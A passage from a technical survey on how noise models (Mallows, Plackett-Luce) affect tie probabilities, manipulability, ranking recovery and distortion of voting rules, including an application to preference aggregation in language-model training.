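| Condorcet criterion | Elect the Condorcet winner if there is one | All scoring rules |
| Majority | Elect any alternative that more than half the voters rank first | All scoring rules except plurality |
| Consistency | If separate parts of the electorate all choose the same winner, so does the whole | Minimax, Kemeny, Copeland |
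| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The winner a cannot start losing to b unless some voter changes the order of a and b | All of the above, plurality included |

Xia proved a matching result for scoring rules in his model. If any distribution in the hull has a Condorcet winner that the rule does not elect, the adversary can make the probability that the rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion exponentially small. Under impartial culture alone, that probability is bounded away from both 0 and 1.

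The axioms that noise does rescue have counterexamples only on or near the boundaries where the winner changes. For most common rules, Flanigan and colleagues prove that a group growing more slowly than √n can almost never change the result, which fits with Xia's B/√n. They also find that noise removes Arrow's impossibility, but this is a trivial consequence of how Arrow defined a dictator. They leave a slightly stronger version of the theorem open.

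Noise also does not make every hard computation easy. Xia and Zheng studied how the time needed to find a Kemeny ranking grows with the number of alternatives. For a large class of noise models, an algorithm whose expected running time stays polynomial against the adversary would imply RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They also proved that a known algorithm is fast with high probability if noise is limited from above, so that φ is low enough on average, and the voters' central rankings are close enough together.

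### Later uses of the polyhedron theorem

The theorem on polyhedra applies to any finite list of possible votes, so its conditions can hold even when some rankings are impossible. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) studies plurality elections with three alternatives in which voters keep changing their votes until nobody can gain by another change. It assumes that two of the six rankings have probability 0. Strict positivity fails for the full list of rankings, but it holds for the four remaining rankings and for the three possible first choices.

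The rankings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 are equally common in the model, so a tie is likely to be between candidates 1 and 2. For an even number of voters, the changes lower total welfare on average if each of these two rankings has a probability above 0.4, and raise it if the probability is below 0.4. This assumes that voters value their second choice more than their last.

*Likelihood of the Existence of Average Justified Representation* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to elections without rankings. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the votes determine a committee with k seats. Average justified representation requires that if a group is large enough to deserve l seats and agrees on at least l candidates, its members approve at least l of the winners on average.

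Some elections have no such committee. For example, suppose twelve voters stand around a square, with four on each side, counting each corner voter on both adjacent sides. Each side has its own candidate, approved by its four voters, and there are three seats. Each side is a third of the electorate, so it deserves one seat, but one of the four candidates must lose. On the losing side, the two corner voters each approve one winner and the other two voters approve none, an average of 1/2 approved winner per voter.

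Han and colleagues asked how often this happens if each voter approves each candidate independently with probability p. With k ≥ 3 seats, there are two thresholds for p. Below the first, 1/k, groups large enough to deserve a seat almost never agree on a candidate, so any committee works. Above the second, nearly every committee has enough approval to satisfy everyone. Between the two, a suitable committee almost never exists. For four seats, the thresholds are 0.25 and about 0.38.

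Away from the thresholds, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to prove this. At a threshold, the expected histogram lies on the boundary, so Han and colleagues need the theorem. Its conditions hold because a single distribution is a closed set and every ballot has positive probability when 0 < p < 1. They construct one polyhedron of profiles with a suitable committee and another of profiles without one. The cones of both polyhedra contain the expected distribution and have full dimension, so the exponent of n is 0 and each event has constant probability.

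## How many voters are needed when dispersion is small?

For any fixed φ above zero, ties under the common voting rules become rare in a large enough electorate, but that electorate may need thousands of voters or more than the world's population. Xia's theorems do not give the number, because they hold the admissible set Π fixed while n grows, so the minimum probability ε is absorbed into the constants. Flanigan and colleagues object that ε is very small in realistic noise models, where a small shock hardly ever reverses someone's whole ranking, so they work out how the error depends on ε.

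### The general bound

Their general bound on ties covers any rule under which a tie requires the histogram to satisfy one of finitely many linear equations. Plurality, Borda, veto and minimax are all of this kind. Whatever profile the adversary starts from, the probability of a tie is at most

C × L × (m!)^(7/4) / (√n × ε^(3/2)),

where C is a constant and L is the number of equations. If ε halves, n has to be eight times as large to keep the same bound. The bound becomes small only when n is well above 1/ε³.

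In the Mallows model, ε is of order φ^(m(m−1)/2) when φ is small. With five alternatives and φ = 0.5, ε is 1/9,765, so 1/ε³ is about 10^12, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. The factor (m!)^(7/4), squared, multiplies the number of voters required by another 19 million.

This is an upper bound on the probability of a tie, so it does not prove that an election needs that many voters. The bound can be loose. Under impartial culture with six alternatives, ε is 1/720 and 1/ε³ is about 370 million, so the bound is uninformative for an electorate of one million. Yet Xia's results imply that the probability of a tie under plurality or Borda is of order 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million voters, up to a constant factor.

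In a footnote, Flanigan and colleagues sketch a lower bound on the number of voters, n. Suppose the noise turns a voter's ranking into each of the other rankings with probability ε and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Unless n is well above 1/(m!·ε), there is a good chance nobody's vote changes, so any tie in the starting profile survives. (The footnote has ε/m! by mistake.) With five alternatives and ε = 1/9,765, the bound requires only that n be well above 80.

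Most of the gap between 80 and 10^12 comes from the proof. It applies a multidimensional Berry-Esseen theorem to the whole histogram and treats every vote as if it had the largest possible effect in the direction where the histogram varies least. The standard deviation in that direction is proportional to √ε, and the theorem's error bound depends on its cube.

A tie is a single equation, however, so we only need to track one number per voter, the amount their ranking contributes to the equation. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions. A voter casts each of the two extreme rankings with probability at least ε, so the variance of their contribution is at least εR²/2. The third moment in the Berry-Esseen theorem is at most R times the variance. The one-dimensional theorem therefore bounds the probability that the equation holds by a constant times 1/√(nε).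 So for ties, n only has to be well above 1/ε, apart from factors that depend on m. In the example, this is about 10^4 instead of 10^12. The power of ε matches the one in the footnote's lower bound.

The objection still applies when there are more alternatives, even with this improvement. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, 1/ε is about 10^16, over a million times the world's population. A bound that uses only ε cannot do much better, because it must also cover the noise in the footnote, which can have the same ε and would need about 3 billion voters. To get useful numbers for the Mallows model, the proof has to use properties of the model other than ε.

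### Rules that respond to small swaps

Flanigan and colleagues do this for four voting rules. The numbers in the last two columns leave out unknown constants:

| Rule | Voters needed to make ties rare | m = 5, φ = 0.5 | m = 10, φ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Well above m^5/φ is enough | 6,250 | 10^7 |
| Borda | Well above m^6/φ is enough | 31,250 | 10^8 |
| Veto | At least order 1/φ^(m−2) | 8 | 10^16 |
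| Minimax | At least order 1/(mφ^(m/2)), rounding m/2 down | 1 | 10^9 |

With five alternatives and φ = 0.5, the lower bounds for veto and minimax are trivial. The difference between the rules matters when φ is small or there are many alternatives.

The plurality proof looks at two alternatives, 1 and 2, and the difference between their numbers of first places. A voter adds 1 to this difference by ranking alternative 1 first, subtracts 1 by ranking alternative 2 first, and otherwise adds 0. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first two outcomes, the variance of the voter's contribution is

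p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)².

Under Mallows noise, the alternative just below a voter's original favourite is φ times as likely as the favourite to come first on the ballot, so no alternative comes first with probability above 1/(1+φ). Therefore (p₁ − p₂)² is at most (p₁ + p₂)/(1+φ), and the variance is at least (p₁ + p₂) × φ/(1+φ).

We add this up over all voters. The winner gets at least n/m first places, since some alternative must. An alternative whose expected number of first places is below n/(2m) reaches n/m with probability at most exp(−n/(6m)), which is negligible in a large electorate. That leaves pairs in which both alternatives have an expected number of at least n/(2m), and the variance of the difference between their first-place counts is then at least φn/(2m).

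The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the probability of a difference of exactly 0 by its error term, because a normal distribution gives probability zero to any single value. Each voter's contribution is within 2 of its mean, so the third moment is at most twice the variance, and the error is at most of order √(m/(nφ)). There are fewer than m² pairs, so the probability of any tie for first place is at most of order m^(5/2)/√(nφ), plus the negligible term. This probability becomes small once n is well above m^5/φ.

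For Borda, the relevant number is how many places separate 1 from 2 on a ballot. If we fix the order of the other alternatives and move 1 through the list, only one position gives any particular separation. Moving 1 by one place from there multiplies the ranking's probability by at least φ. No separation therefore has a probability above 1/(1+φ), so the variance is at least φ/8. One ballot can change the difference in scores by up to m − 1 points, which weakens the Berry-Esseen bound and leads to m^6 instead of m^5.

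### Rules that ignore them

Under veto, only last places count. Suppose every voter starts with alternatives 1 and 2 in the top two positions. Neither has a last place, so they tie, and they stay tied as long as no noisy ballot puts either last. An alternative's chance of coming last is multiplied by φ for each place higher it starts, so a single ballot puts 1 or 2 last with probability at most φ^(m−2). The probability that the n ballots break the tie is therefore at most nφ^(m−2).

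With six alternatives, φ = 0.1 and 1,000 voters, φ^(m−2) is 1/10,000, and the tie survives with probability at least 0.9. About one in ten voters changes their first choice, but changes at the top of the ballot do not break this tie. If half of the 1,000 voters start with 1 first and 2 second, and the other half start with the reverse, the probability of a tie between 1 and 2 is about 2% under plurality and slightly less under Borda.

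Minimax needs a more complicated starting profile. Flanigan and colleagues divide the other alternatives into two equal groups. Half of the voters rank 1 first and half rank 2 first. Every voter ranks one group between 1 and 2 and the other group below both, with each group in the middle equally often. Alternatives 1 and 2 then beat everyone else by three to one and tie with each other. A voter changes this tie only by reversing 1 and 2, which are m/2 places apart, and this happens with a probability of at most (m/2)φ^(m/2). With six alternatives, φ = 0.1 and 1,000 voters, about 2.6 voters reverse them on average. The probability that 1 and 2 still tie, either because no voter reverses them or because equally many voters do so in each direction, is about 26%.

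Reducing the noise therefore costs some rules far more than others. If φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10 with six alternatives, doubling the electorate is enough to keep the same bound under plurality or Borda. The lower bound rises by a factor of 2³ = 8 under minimax and 2⁴ = 16 under veto. (The paper gives the last figure as 32.)

The same division appears when voters misreport their rankings. Groups of up to n^p voters, where p is below one half, can almost never gain by doing so once n is well above (m^5/φ)^(1/(1−2p)) for plurality or (m^8/φ)^(1/(1−2p)) for Borda. The paper's summary table has 1 − p in the exponent, but its propositions give 1 − 2p. With p = 1/4, five alternatives and φ = 0.5, the plurality figure is 39 million voters, whereas the misprinted exponent would give about 115,000.

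Under veto, one manipulator may be enough even when n is large. If the starting profile again has 1 and 2 on top of every ballot, and each of the other alternatives comes last equally often, then after the noise 1 and 2 probably still have no last places, while all the others have some. A voter who prefers 1 to 2 can then move 2 to the bottom and make 1 the sole winner. Avoiding this again requires n of at least order 1/φ^(m−2). For minimax, n must be at least of order 1/(mφ^(m/4)), with m/4 rounded down.

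### How fast can φ shrink?

If the lower bound on φ falls well below 1/n as the electorate grows, the adversary can defeat every rule, because probably no vote changes. For plurality and Borda with a fixed number of alternatives, the rates above imply that ties become rare whenever nφ grows without limit, so φ can shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

Veto needs much more dispersion. Its lower bound requires nφ^(m−2) to grow, so φ has to stay well above n^(−1/(m−2)). This is also enough. On each ballot, one of any two given alternatives comes last with probability at least (2/m)φ^(m−2), and the variance argument for plurality, applied to last places, shows that ties are rare when n is well above m^5/φ^(m−2). For minimax, φ has to stay well above n^(−1/⌊m/2⌋), and may have to be larger still, because no matching upper bound is known.

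With six alternatives and a million voters, the borderline value of φ is of order 0.000001 for plurality and Borda, 0.03 for veto, and at least 0.01 for minimax. A theorem that allows φ to shrink must therefore be stated for a specific voting rule. Assuming a fixed lower bound on φ avoids this complication but hides how much the rules differ.

Whether a result needs strict positivity also depends on the rule, because the useful condition is that the noise varies whatever the rule counts. The plurality proof requires only that no alternative is nearly certain to come first on a ballot. Suppose the noise only swaps a voter's top two alternatives, with probability φ/(1+φ). Most rankings are then impossible, so ε is 0, but ties under plurality become rare at the same rate as before. This noise never changes which alternative a voter ranks last, so under veto a tie in the starting profile always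 remains.

For plurality, Xia's theorem on polyhedra likewise requires a minimum probability only for each first choice. With five alternatives and φ = 0.5, the least likely first choice has probability 1/31, compared with 1/9,765 for the least likely ranking.

Real data also show a contrast between veto and Borda, but for a different reason. In PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, Xia found ties in 1.6% of elections under Borda and 31.3% under veto. He attributes the high figure for veto to elections with more alternatives than voters. If there are at least two more alternatives than voters, at least two alternatives are ranked last by no one and tie for the win, however noisy the votes are.

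### Hidden constants and shared errors

Xia acknowledges that his constants depend on the number of alternatives and on Π. In his paper on tied elections, he calls this limitation and the need for strict positivity mild, partly because many classical models, including Mallows, are strictly positive. Flanigan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a model can be strictly positive with an ε so small that the guarantee is useless. Both are right, but for different numbers of alternatives. With three alternatives and φ = 0.5, ε is 1/21 and the constants are unlikely to matter much. With ten, whether a theorem applies to any real electorate can depend on them.

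The problem also affects results about what no voting rule can achieve. Xia warns that the constant in his B/√n bound for the Condorcet criterion and participation may be exponential in m. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the best rules improve as n grows, but not how often they fail in an election with ten alternatives and a thousand voters. He adds that removing this limitation, or the assumption that votes are independent, may require "breakthroughs in probability theory".

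Independence matters because shared errors reduce the effective number of voters. If voters come in groups of 100 who all make the same error and cast the same vote, a million voters provide only 10,000 independent draws. A tie probability of order 1/√n then becomes ten times as large. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption might be relaxed for noise that rarely changes opinions drastically, but they leave this to future work.

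Xia's second adversary, who changes a share ψ of the votes after seeing them, breaks independence in a more extreme way. The effect is especially large for groups that want to elect the alternative that would otherwise come last. Without the adversary, the probability that some group of B voters can elect that alternative by misreporting is of order (B/√n)^(m−1) under scoring rules other than veto. With four alternatives, a million voters and a group of ten, this probability is about one in a million, up to a constant. With the adversary, it no longer shrinks as n grows, for any fixed ψ above zero. A model of correlated errors must limit the correlation much more tightly to keep the original guarantees.

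Other recent papers avoid the two assumptions by addressing a different question. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* studies rules that treat voters and alternatives equally and choose a single winner at every profile where any such rule could do so. These rules maximise the probability of meeting these requirements under every distribution over profiles, so the result needs neither strict positivity nor independence. But the maximum can be low, or even zero if the distribution is concentrated on profiles where no rule can meet the requirements. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* replaces ε with a parameter for the strength of the Gumbel noise, but it assumes the limit of infinitely many voters, so it gives no electorate size.

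When no adversary chooses the profile, low dispersion can make elections harder to manipulate. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* describes a critical level of agreement in the perturbed culture, where all voters share one central ranking. A large electorate is open to manipulation by groups below this level and almost always immune above it. The level depends on the voting rule, and for instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, any positive agreement is enough. Less noise makes these elections safer because it brings the votes closer to a shared ranking, whereas in the smoothed model it brings them closer to whatever profile the adversary has chosen.

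## Do other aims of aggregation need the same bound?

To recover a true ranking from Mallows votes, we need the dispersion φ to stay away from 1, not 0, since a single vote is enough at φ = 0. Xia's theorems need a lower bound on dispersion because an adversary chooses each voter's distribution. Without an adversary, the bound may not matter. It does matter for estimating Plackett-Luce weights, since we learn little about the weight of an alternative that hardly ever wins. Some noise can help elect an alternative with high total utility.

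### Recovering a true ranking

Suppose there is a correct ranking, and every vote is an independent Mallows draw centred on it, with the same φ. For any ranking r, let T be its total Kendall tau distance from the n votes. If r were correct, the votes would have probability

φ^T / Z^n.

Z does not depend on r, and φ is below 1, so the ranking with the smallest T makes the votes most probable. Kemeny's rule returns this ranking, which is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the central ranking. We can apply the rule without knowing φ.

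The three friends' votes were 123, 213 and 132. Their total distance is 2 from the ranking 123, 3 from either 213 or 132, and at least 6 from each of the other three rankings. At φ = 0.5, these votes are twice as probable if 123 is correct as if 213 or 132 is, and at least 16 times as probable as if any of the other three is.

If voters differ in reliability, the same calculation gives a weighted version of Kemeny's rule, which weights each voter's distance by λ = −ln φ. A voter with φ = 0.1 then counts as much as about 22 voters with φ = 0.9. A voter with φ = 1 has no weight, and one with φ = 0 overrules everybody whose φ is positive.

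In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) ask how many votes a rule needs to return the correct ranking with probability at least 1 − η. They prove that under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny's rule with ties broken at random. Kemeny's rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for this model, but that alone does not imply the result, and they give another noise model where the maximum-likelihood rule is not the best. A maximum-likelihood rule has the highest success rate on average over all m! possible correct rankings, but it could do badly on some of them. In the Mallows model, relabelling the alternatives turns any correct ranking into any other, so Kemeny's rule does equally well on all of them, and no rule can have a better worst case.

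We can work out a sufficient number of votes from the pairwise majorities, because Kemeny's rule returns the correct ranking whenever every majority agrees with it. Take two alternatives a and b, with a above b in the correct ranking. Each vote has them in this order with probability at least 1/(1+φ), the value for neighbours, so the expected lead of a over b, as a share of the votes, is at least

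δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

Each vote adds +1 or −1 to this lead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fails to lead with probability at most exp(−nδ²/2). There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the probability that some majority is wrong is at most m(m−1)/2 times as large. This is no more than η if

n ≥ 2 × ((1+φ)/(1−φ))² × ln(m(m−1)/(2η)).

For η = 0.05, these numbers of votes are enough:

| φ | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 100 alternatives |
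| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 123 | 208 |
| 0.9 | 3,826 | 4,912 | 8,306 |
| 0.99 | 420,000 | 539,000 | 911,000 |

Caragiannis and colleagues use the same argument, but their constant is four times too small. They apply Hoeffding's inequality as if each vote's effect on the lead had a range of 1, but the effect can be +1 or −1, which is a range of 2. The error does not affect how the number grows with m or η.

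The number of votes needed increases with φ, so if every φ up to some φ_max is allowed, the number needed at φ_max is enough for all of them. The admissible values of φ don't have to be strictly positive. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, where the general bound on ties was useless, 123 votes are enough. Going from five alternatives to a hundred only about doubles the number needed.

A bound that keeps φ away from 1 is unavoidable. Suppose we know that the correct ranking is either 1, 2, 3 or 2, 1, 3. Any vote is 1/φ times as likely under the ranking that agrees with it about 1 and 2, so the only useful information in the votes is how many rank 1 above 2. At φ = 0.9, each vote ranks 1 and 2 in the correct order with probability 52.6%, and even the best rule needs about 970 votes to be right 95% of the time. At φ = 0.99, it needs about 107,000. If 1 − φ shrinks like 1/√n or faster as the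 number of voters n grows, the probability of choosing the wrong ranking does not tend to zero.

### Which rules recover it?

Other rules besides Kemeny's also work with so few votes. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the ranking that agrees with every majority, whenever such a ranking exists. Copeland's rule, ranked pairs, Slater's rule and Schulze's rule all have this property. For a fixed φ, all of them need at most on the order of ln(m/η) votes, and no rule can improve on that order.

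Plurality does much worse. To return a whole ranking, it has to sort the alternatives by their numbers of first places, and the alternatives near the bottom hardly ever get any. The one in place i of the correct ranking comes first with probability proportional to φ^(i−1). Until one of the last two alternatives gets a first place, plurality has no way to tell which of them is better. Caragiannis and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of votes, valid for η up to 1/4:

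n ≥ (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)) / (8φ^(m−2)).

With ten alternatives, this is 64 votes at φ = 0.5 but 13.9 million at φ = 0.1, where the table gives 21 for the pairwise-majority rules. At φ = 0, every vote puts the same alternative first, so plurality can never rank the others. Plurality therefore needs φ to be bounded away from both 0 and 1. Veto has a similar problem with the top two alternatives, which are rarely ranked last when φ is small. If plurality only has to find the best alternative, φ can be close to 0, because that alternative's lead in first places grows as φ falls.

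Borda needs at most on the order of m² ln(m/η) votes, because every position on a ballot affects the score. The bound extends to any scoring rule that gives each place more points than the next, though it grows as the steps between places become more unequal.

These results depend on the Mallows formula, but Caragiannis and colleagues also give a weaker result for every noise model in which a ranking becomes less likely as its Kendall tau distance from the correct one increases, at whatever rate. Under these models, all pairwise-majority consistent rules still find the correct ranking in the limit of infinitely many votes. No single number of votes is enough for the whole class, since it includes models arbitrarily close to uniform.

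Finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every profile. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* combines tests that fix the order of many pairs in advance with integer programming, and solves instances with up to about a thousand candidates. When the majorities are consistent, sorting by them gives the Kemeny ranking, so these methods are unnecessary. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, recall a condition under which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all return the same ranking: if a beats b and b beats c, then a has to beat c by at least the larger of the two margins. Mallows probabilities satisfy it for φ below 1, since voters are less likely to reverse alternatives that are further apart. With enough votes from a Mallows model, the three rules therefore return the same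 ranking.

### Estimating Plackett-Luce weights

Maximum likelihood is also the usual way to estimate Plackett-Luce weights, but the estimate sometimes doesn't exist. Suppose only the first two friends vote, with the rankings 123 and 213. The pizzeria (3) comes last both times. Lowering its weight always makes these votes more probable, but the weight must stay positive, so no set of weights maximizes the likelihood.

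The same thing happens whenever the alternatives split into two groups and no member of the second group finishes above a member of the first. Multiplying all the second group's weights by the same number below 1 makes picks from the first group more likely, because the competing weights are smaller. Picks within the second group happen only after the whole first group has been picked, so their probabilities stay the same. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the second group's weights approach zero.

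Lester Ford showed in 1957 that this is the only obstacle for pairwise comparisons, and David Hunter extended the condition to Plackett-Luce rankings in 2004. The estimate exists and is unique up to a common factor if, for every split of the alternatives into two groups, some member of each group finishes above some member of the other at least once. Adding the third friend's vote, 132, satisfies this condition, because the pizzeria now finishes above the noodle bar once and the noodle bar had already finished above the café. The estimated weights are 0.705 for the café, 0.205 for the noodle bar and 0.091 for the pizzeria.

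In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a stronger condition than Ford's for pairwise comparisons. They require each alternative to beat every other at least once, which takes at least 90 comparisons with ten alternatives. Ford's condition can hold after ten comparisons, if 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on until 10 beats 1.

Either condition is hard to meet when the weights are very unequal. If two alternatives have weights of 1,000 and 1, the lighter one wins a comparison with probability 1/1,001. After 1,000 comparisons there is a 37% chance that it has never won, in which case no estimate exists. It takes about 3,000 comparisons to reduce that chance to 5%. We can always get an estimate by adding a fictitious half-win to each side, but this adds no information. A thousand straight wins have probability 0.905 if the true ratio is 10,000 and 0.999 if it is a million,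 so they are very weak evidence for one ratio over the other.

The estimate is also imprecise when it does exist. If p is the probability that the heavier alternative wins, the estimated logarithm of the weight ratio has a standard error of about

1 / √(n × p(1−p)).

For equal weights, p(1−p) is 1/4, and 400 comparisons give a standard error of about 10% in the ratio. For weights of 1,000 and 1, p(1−p) is about 1/1,000, and the same precision takes about 100,000 comparisons. For a ratio of R, p(1−p) equals R/(1+R)², so the error grows like √(R/n) when R is large. An error bound that holds for all allowed weights therefore requires a limit on R. For a fixed number of alternatives, limiting R is the same as keeping the weights away from zero when they are scaled to sum to 1.

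So this aim needs the same bound as Xia's theorems, even though there is no adversary and all voters share the same weights. The bound is necessary only if one sample size must work for all positive weights, because any fixed positive weights will become clear with enough votes.

The largest ratio can also make estimation look harder than it is. Suppose a third alternative has a weight of about 32, between the other two at 1,000 and 1. We can compare it with each of them and multiply the estimated ratios. Each ratio is about 32 to 1, and about 13,500 comparisons in total give the precision that took 100,000 before. The difficulty depends on whether a chain of reasonably even contests connects the alternatives. A bound on the largest ratio guarantees this by making the direct contest between every pair reasonably even.

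Maximum noise makes it impossible to recover a Mallows ranking, but it is the best case for estimating the ratio of two Plackett-Luce weights. The two aims still don't conflict. With weights of 1.02 and 1, for example, 400 comparisons give the ratio to within about 10%, which is too imprecise to show which alternative has the larger weight.

If voters have different weights for the alternatives, a single set of fitted weights may not describe any of them. Gölz and colleagues point out that, under their sampling of pairs, the alternative with the largest fitted weight is the one with the highest Borda score. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much the voters would gain from each alternative.

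### Choosing an alternative with high total utility

Suppose each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every alternative, and we want the alternative with the highest average utility, but the voters submit only rankings. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* models each voter's ranking with Plackett-Luce weights of e^(βu), where u is the voter's utility for an alternative and a larger β means less noise. No weight can be more than e^β times another, so an upper bound on β again keeps the weights away from zero.

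The distortion of a voting rule is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the rule obtains, in the worst case over all populations of voters. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the rule may obtain only a third of what was possible. The results below are for infinitely many voters unless a sample size is given, so the loss does not come from sampling error.

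Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each voter makes only one comparison and there are many alternatives, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

f(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* concludes that the unavoidable loss grows as noise decreases.

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of voters have utility 1 for alternative a and 0 for each of its rivals. The other 80% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for each rival. A voter in the minority prefers a to any rival with probability 0.993, while a voter in the majority prefers the rival with probability 0.622. With these shares, a gets half the votes against each rival, and the rivals also tie with one another. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish a from the rest, although its average utility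 is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080. A rule based only on these comparisons will usually pick one of the rivals, and a's average utility is 2.5 times as high.

The votes fail to reflect that the minority cares ten times as much. A utility difference of 1 raises a voter's probability of reporting their true order by 0.493 above one half, and a difference of 0.1 raises it by 0.122, so the stronger preference has only four times the effect. At β = 1 it has about nine times the effect, which is nearly proportional. At β = 50 the two effects are almost equal, because both voters nearly always report their true order. The function f(β) measures this distortion. It is the effect per unit of utility of a very slight preference, divided by the effect per unit of utility of the strongest possible one.

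Complete rankings contain more information than single comparisons. In the example, a tends to be at the top of some ballots and near the bottom of many others, and a rule designed to look for this pattern could detect it. But the lower bound still holds for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other, at most a 1/m chance of winning. Most rules that people take seriously meet this condition.

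One rule reaches the lower bound exactly. Maximal lotteries picks a winner at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in pairwise votes. Borda and Copeland come fairly close:

| β | Largest weight ratio e^β | Lower bound f(β), reached by maximal lotteries | Borda and Copeland, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
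| 5 | 148 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The last column combines two bounds. If one alternative gets at least half the votes against another, the second's average utility is at most f(β) times the first's. For each rival, a Copeland winner gets at least half the votes either against that rival or against a third alternative that itself gets at least half against the rival. Applying the bound twice therefore gives a distortion of at most f(β)², which Gölz and colleagues also proved for Borda. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves a bound of 2f(β) for both rules, which is an improvement only when f(β) is above 2, or β is above about 3.8. For large β, neither rule can guarantee a distortion much below β, so the bounds for these two rules can't be improved much.

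Plurality depends much more heavily on the bound, because similar alternatives split the vote. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and β = 5, and 1.7% of voters have utility 1 for alternative 1 and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has utility 0 for alternative 1 and 1 for the rest. Alternative 1 gets about 1.03% of first places and each of the others gets just under 1%, so plurality elects alternative 1, and the distortion is about 58. When there are at least e^β alternatives, the distortion of plurality is at least about e^β/2, so it grows at least linearly with the largest weight ratio, e^β, while for Borda and Copeland it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. If the ratio can be as high as 1,000, the distortion is at most 6.9 for Borda but can be about 500 for plurality.

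Electing a random voter's first choice can be bad no matter how many voters there are. If every voter has their own favourite with utility 1, and all of them have utility 0.9 for the same compromise, they rarely rank the compromise first when noise is low. The distortion then approaches 0.9 times the number of favourites.

More noise is not always better in a finite sample. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a guarantee that includes the sampling error. If W is the best achievable average utility, their method obtains at least

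W/f(β) − 2e/β,

where e is an upper limit on the average margin by which any other lottery could beat the chosen one. It shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Halving β doubles the second term, which takes about four times as many comparisons to undo. For W = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the guaranteed utility is 0.30 at β = 0.1, 0.45 at β = 0.7 and 0.19 at β = 5. The best noise level is somewhere in the middle, and it moves towards more noise as the sample grows.

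Both papers were motivated by the training of language models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits one set of weights to everybody's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to its original behaviour, but a method based on maximal lotteries keeps the distortion at or below f(β). Brodkey and colleagues extend the f(β) guarantee to overlapping groups of users. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their method lowered the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08.

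### Distances instead of utilities

Low distortion does not always require a bound on the weight ratio. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) places voters and alternatives in a space, such as a map of political positions, and treats a voter's distance from the winner as a cost. Distortion here is the winner's total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost. An alternative at distance x has weight x^(−θ), where a larger θ means less noise. Since x can be arbitrarily small, the ratio between two weights has no upper limit. A voter at exactly the same point as an alternative always ranks it first, so the model is not strictly positive.

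Some rules nevertheless have a distortion that stays bounded for any number of alternatives:

| Rule | Distortion without noise | Distortion at θ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | Bounded for all m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | About 1.21m − 1 |
| Random voter's first choice | 3 | Grows at least like √m |

Without noise, following a random voter is safer than using Copeland, because a voter's favourite is at least as close to them as the best alternative is. With noise, Copeland is safer. A voter facing many distant alternatives will quite often rank one of them first, whereas Copeland compares two alternatives at a time, so the number of others does not matter.

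With no limit on the weight ratio, Borda's distortion depends on the noise level. It stays bounded for θ up to 2, but above 2 it grows like m^(1−2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4.

With two alternatives, Goyal and Sarmasarkar find the exact distortion of majority voting. It is 1.46 at θ = 1.2, 1.41 at θ = 2, 1.84 at θ = 4 and 3 without noise. Moderate noise is again best, even though this result assumes a very large electorate. Noise gives more influence to voters who are much closer to one alternative than to the other, but too much noise weakens their influence too.

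The noise has to depend on how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another. Goyal and Sarmasarkar leave out the Mallows model because a voter's chance of reversing two alternatives depends only on their places in the central ranking, not on how far they are from the voter. Suppose two voters have the same central ranking and the same φ, but one slightly prefers the café to the noodle bar and the other can't stand noodles. Under Mallows, they are equally likely to reverse the two. Raising φ makes both votes less reliable without showing whose preference is stronger.

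## How dispersed are real rankings?

Researchers have fitted both models to sports rankings, music charts, food preferences and elections. The rankings in these data differ a lot, but most of the variation is between rankers or between days. Xia's theorems require a lower bound on the noise in a single voter's ranking, and that noise is harder to measure.

### Teams, songs and cyclists

Boehmer and colleagues used three data sets in which the number of alternatives varies widely. The first contains media outlets' weekly rankings of American college football teams. Some outlets cover only the top division and others cover two, so the profiles range from about 120 to 260 teams. The second uses Spotify's daily top 200 songs in different countries. Each profile contains one country's daily rankings for one month and leaves out any song that missed a day's chart. The third uses the Tour de France.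 Each profile covers one edition of the race, with a ranking for each stage, and includes only riders who finished every stage.

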